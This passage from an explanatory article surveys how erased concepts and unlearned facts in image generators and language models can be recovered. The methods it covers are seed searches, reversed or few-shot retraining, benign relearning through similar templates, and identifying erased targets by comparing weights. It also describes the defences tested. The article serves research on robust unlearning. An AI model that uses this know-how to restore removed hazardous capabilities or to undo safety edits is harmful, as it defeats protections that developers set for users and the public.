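A score of 1 means that the seeds for the erased concept are as typical as those for other pictures, and successful erasure should produce a much higher score. Rusanovsky and colleagues illustrate a well-erased concept with a score of 43, but the highest score in their experiments was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD. Many models scored about the same as the original model, and some scored below 1. They also found several very different seeds that reproduced the same picture.

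The result is weaker evidence of remaining knowledge than it may seem. By the formula above, a seed's likelihood depends only on its overall size, so a "likely" seed is one of ordinary size. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of such seeds produce a church. The score therefore doesn't measure how often the model would generate a church by chance, or how likely the finished image is under the model. The examiner also supplies the picture, and a model that had never learned about churches might reproduce it by combining general shapes and textures.

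Xiang and colleagues use a related test, TINA+, which works backwards from images without text. It is more informative about concepts because they also ran it on the original model. ESD and UCE made little difference to its success rate. For nudity, the test succeeded in 42.4% of cases with the original model, 39.0% after ESD and 41.5% after UCE. For one celebrity's face, success fell only from 100% to 96% after ESD.

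### Brief further training

Someone with the weights can also train the model further. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, did this to Stable Diffusion 1.4 after ESD or UCE had removed one of ten objects. One of their tests reverses ESD's training objective, and the other trains the model on a small set of pictures of the object. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object, averaged over the ten objects.

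| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed training | After training on pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Reversed training fully restored the objects that ESD had removed. In a timing test on one object, both kinds of training took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Erasure with ESD or UCE is therefore weak protection for a model with public weights.

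It is less certain that the objects had been hidden in the weights all along. Liu and Zhang trained on pictures using DreamBooth, which is designed to teach image generators new subjects from a few examples, so it might have taught churches to a model that had never learned them. Testing such a model as a control would settle the matter, but they did not have one. The targets in the formula for reversed training also seem to come from the original model, although the text describes the signals as internal to the edited one. If the original model did supply them, reversed training would also be a form of teaching.

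Some results suggest that training an erased model on pictures teaches it something new. Liu and Zhang scored artistic styles by how well each picture matched a description of the style. For Caravaggio, the original model scored 0.226, the ESD model 0.099, and the ESD model after training on pictures 0.971. A model that was only recovering old knowledge should not score so far above the original. The training could also make an object harder for the model to draw. UCE had left golf balls recognisable in 68.5% of pictures, and training on pictures of golf balls reduced this to 15.0%.

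### Finding out what a model has forgotten

A company may not want to reveal whose faces it has removed from a model. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who has both the original and the edited weights can often find out what was erased within seconds. Their program listed every concept that UCE had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and no others, for sets of up to 20 objects. For ESD, it was right every time with one or three objects. With five, it was right 94% of the time in the main results and 100% in a later comparison.

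The program did equally well on models edited with STEREO, so an erased concept can still be identified even when the method makes it hard to restore. Comparing pictures from the two models is much less effective, because erasure changes neighbouring concepts too. When five objects were erased with ESD, this comparison found only 16.2% of them, even with Deng and colleagues specifying how many to look for.

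The finding resembles the Streisand effect in classifiers, but it concerns the choice of target and doesn't show whether the concept can return. It also requires the original weights to be public and the erased concept to be on the program's list of candidates. Most of the tests used common objects, which are more likely to be on such a list than a private person's name.

### Separating hidden knowledge from new teaching

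Language models allow a cleaner version of the retraining test. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) train an unlearned model on some of the removed facts and test it on others.

Suppose a model has unlearned the birthdays of 100 people, and someone then trains it on 80 of them. If it now knows those 80, that shows only that it can learn. If it also starts to answer correctly about the other 20, that knowledge must already have been in its weights, and the training made it accessible. This argument holds only if the facts tested can't be worked out from the facts used in training, and if accuracy rises above what guessing would achieve.

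Further training can restore erased knowledge even when the training data includes none of the removed facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* cites Deeb and Roger, who restored a model's answers on business by training it on unrelated subjects such as chemistry. Researchers call this benign relearning. A customer could cause it accidentally while adapting a model to an ordinary task.

### Recovery through sentence structure

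The usual explanation for benign relearning is that training on related text brings back forgotten knowledge. Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, supported this, with stronger recovery when the new training text was closer to the forgotten topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* criticizes that comparison because the sets of text differed in size, so the models received different amounts of training, and because BLUR measured recovery only at the end, although it often peaked earlier.

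When the researchers gave each run the same amount of training and compared the best scores, related text lost most of its advantage. They tested gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a related method designed to avoid the collapse that gradient ascent can cause. On questions about Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler restored the original answers about as well as text about the novels did. The researchers measured recovery by word overlap with the original model's answers, so some of it may have been recovered fluency rather than knowledge.

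The main experiment uses TOFU's invented authors and a stricter measure, which counts an answer as recovered only if it contains an author's exact full name. The researchers used gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB to remove knowledge of ten authors from a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights. They then trained the model on one of two sets of harmless questions and answers. One set covered other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other covered the full names of different authors, with questions worded much like the forgotten ones.

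To compare wording, they used the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer string).

"Kitten" becomes "sitting" in three changes, and the longer word has seven letters, so their similarity is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten ones, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

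With all three unlearning methods, relearning from similarly worded questions about other authors consistently restored more of the forgotten names than relearning from questions about the same authors. This happened even though only the questions about the same authors could mention those names. The names were invented and could not be guessed from other authors' names, so they must have survived in the weights. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than the other two methods did but was substantially more vulnerable to relearning, and the similarly worded questions could restore them completely.

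The researchers explain this by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. They track the ratio

(average loss on template words) / (average loss on the name).

A ratio of 3 means the loss is three times as high on the template as on the name. The ratio rose during unlearning, so the methods were mainly suppressing the standard phrasing, which all the forgotten answers shared. Training on similar sentences restores the phrasing, and the model then produces the name again.

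Their remedy is to paraphrase the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning, so that no single template stands out. With gradient ascent, the ratio then settled near 1, and after enough unlearning the names did not return. Paraphrasing also reduced the damage to other knowledge, though much of it was still damaged. On questions about the retained authors, word overlap with the correct answers was 0.41, compared with 0.10 without paraphrasing. The method adds little work, since another language model wrote the paraphrases. However, the relearning test used the original wording, and training on more varied questions might recover more.

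### Neurons that hide knowledge

If unlearning suppresses the path to a fact, something in the network must be doing the suppressing. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, look for it by estimating how much each neuron contributes to the forgotten answer:

contribution = activation × ∂P(answer)/∂(activation).

A neuron's contribution is positive if it makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely. If an unlearning method erases a fact, the positive contributions should shrink. In a Llama-3.2 model, the six existing methods in the study, including RMU, mostly increased the negative contributions instead. Yang and colleagues call neurons that start to suppress the answer in this way *spurious unlearning neurons*.

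Suppose the neurons supporting an answer contribute 0.5 in total, and unlearning gives other neurons a combined contribution of −0.5. The answer disappears, but everything that produced it remains, so the answer can return if later training disturbs the suppressing neurons. The formula for these contributions only estimates the effect of small changes in activation, so its results are only indirect evidence of where a fact is stored.

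Yang and colleagues, who developed the SSIUU method, combined this analysis with retraining tests like Deeb and Roger's, using models with about 3 billion weights. After unlearning, they trained each model on a tenth of the forgotten items and tested it on the rest. One set of questions was about real celebrities, with three possible answers each, and the other was TOFU, scored by word overlap.

| Model | Celebrities, Llama-3.2 | Celebrities, Qwen-2.5 | TOFU, Llama-3.2 |
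|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 91.9% | 78.8% | 90.4% |
| RMU, then retraining | 52.6% | 42.1% | 88.0% |
| Gradient ascent, then retraining | 68.4% | 52.6% | 48.7% |
| NPO, then retraining | 18.3% | 23.3% | model collapsed |
| SSIUU, then retraining | 14.8% | 4.8% | 31.8% |

The TOFU result is strong evidence that RMU left knowledge behind. Word overlap rose from 14.0% after unlearning to 88.0% after retraining, almost the original level, whereas answers to the wrong questions overlap by only about 20%. The facts are less independent than birthdays, because several questions concern the same author and their answers may share a name, but this is unlikely to explain such a large rise. In the original RMU experiments, linear probes found hardly any hazardous knowledge in the activations. Those experiments used a different model and different data, but the contrast suggests that probes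 can miss knowledge that is easy to restore.

The celebrity results are harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues dropped the questions that an unlearned model answered correctly, so every model started at 0%. A model that guessed at random after retraining would score 33%. RMU's 52.6% on Llama is well above that, but its 42.1% on Qwen is closer to it. The reported scores are also the highest that each model reached during retraining, which tends to make recovery look larger.

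Against the same baseline, most of the scores after harmless training show little clear recovery. After Yang and colleagues trained the models on general instructions, RMU scored 14.3% on Llama and 23.8% on Qwen, both below the level expected from guessing. Gradient ascent on Qwen clearly recovered, reaching 63.6%, but most of the other scores could reflect changed guesses. On TOFU, RMU's overlap after harmless training was 20.3%, about the same as for mismatched answers. In these tests, RMU failed when the training data included some of the forgotten facts, but there is little sign that ordinary training undid it.

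SSIUU adds a penalty to an existing unlearning loss:

unlearning loss + λ · change in the negative contributions.

The penalty discourages the model from developing new suppressing neurons, so it has to weaken the supporting ones. On the celebrity questions with Llama, SSIUU reduced accuracy on retained facts from 89.2% to 84.7% and on general tests from 57.4% to 56.3%. RMU kept the same general accuracy but only 77.8% on retained facts. SSIUU showed the least recovery in all three columns of the table, but its 31.8% on TOFU is still above the level for mismatched answers, so it may not have removed everything. Yang and colleagues did not test ELM.

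### Erasure built to resist recovery

Developers have tried to anticipate recovery tests when erasing concepts from image generators. STEREO searches for text inputs that bring back the erased concept and trains the model against them. This works well against other text searches but less well against tests that don't use text. When Xiang and colleagues applied one such test, TINA+, to STEREO models, it recovered Van Gogh's style in 46% of cases and a celebrity's face in 94%. For nudity, the rate was 47.5%, slightly above the original model's 42.4%.

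Xiang and colleagues' own method, VisualErase, reduced these rates to zero for the Van Gogh style and for nudity, and to 6% for the face. The style remained recoverable in 66% of cases when they trained only with prompts, and in 2% when they trained only without prompts.

The success of erasure also depended on which weights were changed. When VisualErase changed only the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, the same ones UCE edits, TINA+ still recovered the style in 46% of cases. This supports the view that editing the link between words and images leaves much of the model's ability to draw the concept intact.

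Image quality fell slightly with VisualErase and somewhat more with STEREO, which raised FID to 15.8 in the Van Gogh test, compared with 14.7 for VisualErase. Without the term that preserves other pictures, VisualErase's FID was 22.0. VisualErase removed the style in 14 minutes on one high-end processor, compared with 30 for STEREO, but it also needs its pairs of images. When the erased concept was nudity, FID rose to 15.5, and some pictures contained blurred patches resembling censorship.

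These results come from VisualErase's developers, who also created TINA+, the hardest of the seven tests. The Van Gogh tests had about 50 cases each, so a result of zero is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 6%. More importantly, none of the seven tests retrains the model, which is how Liu and Zhang restored objects erased by ESD and UCE.

### Starting again with a fresh network

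In distillation, a developer trains a new network, with random initial weights, to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Knowledge that remains in the old weights but never affects those outputs can't pass to the new network. The new network can still learn knowledge that affects the outputs, even if it only slightly changes the probabilities of some words. Distillation is also much more expensive than editing a few layers, because the developer has to train another network.

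Filtering the data before training is more thorough, because the model never learns from the examples that the filter removes. It requires a full training run, and its benefit depends on how much the filter misses. Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on filtered data, still produced about half as many pictures flagged for nudity as version 1.4. As the Spiderman example showed, even a perfect filter may leave a model able to draw something close to the missing concept. Filtering also cannot stop someone who has the weights from teaching the model the concept later.
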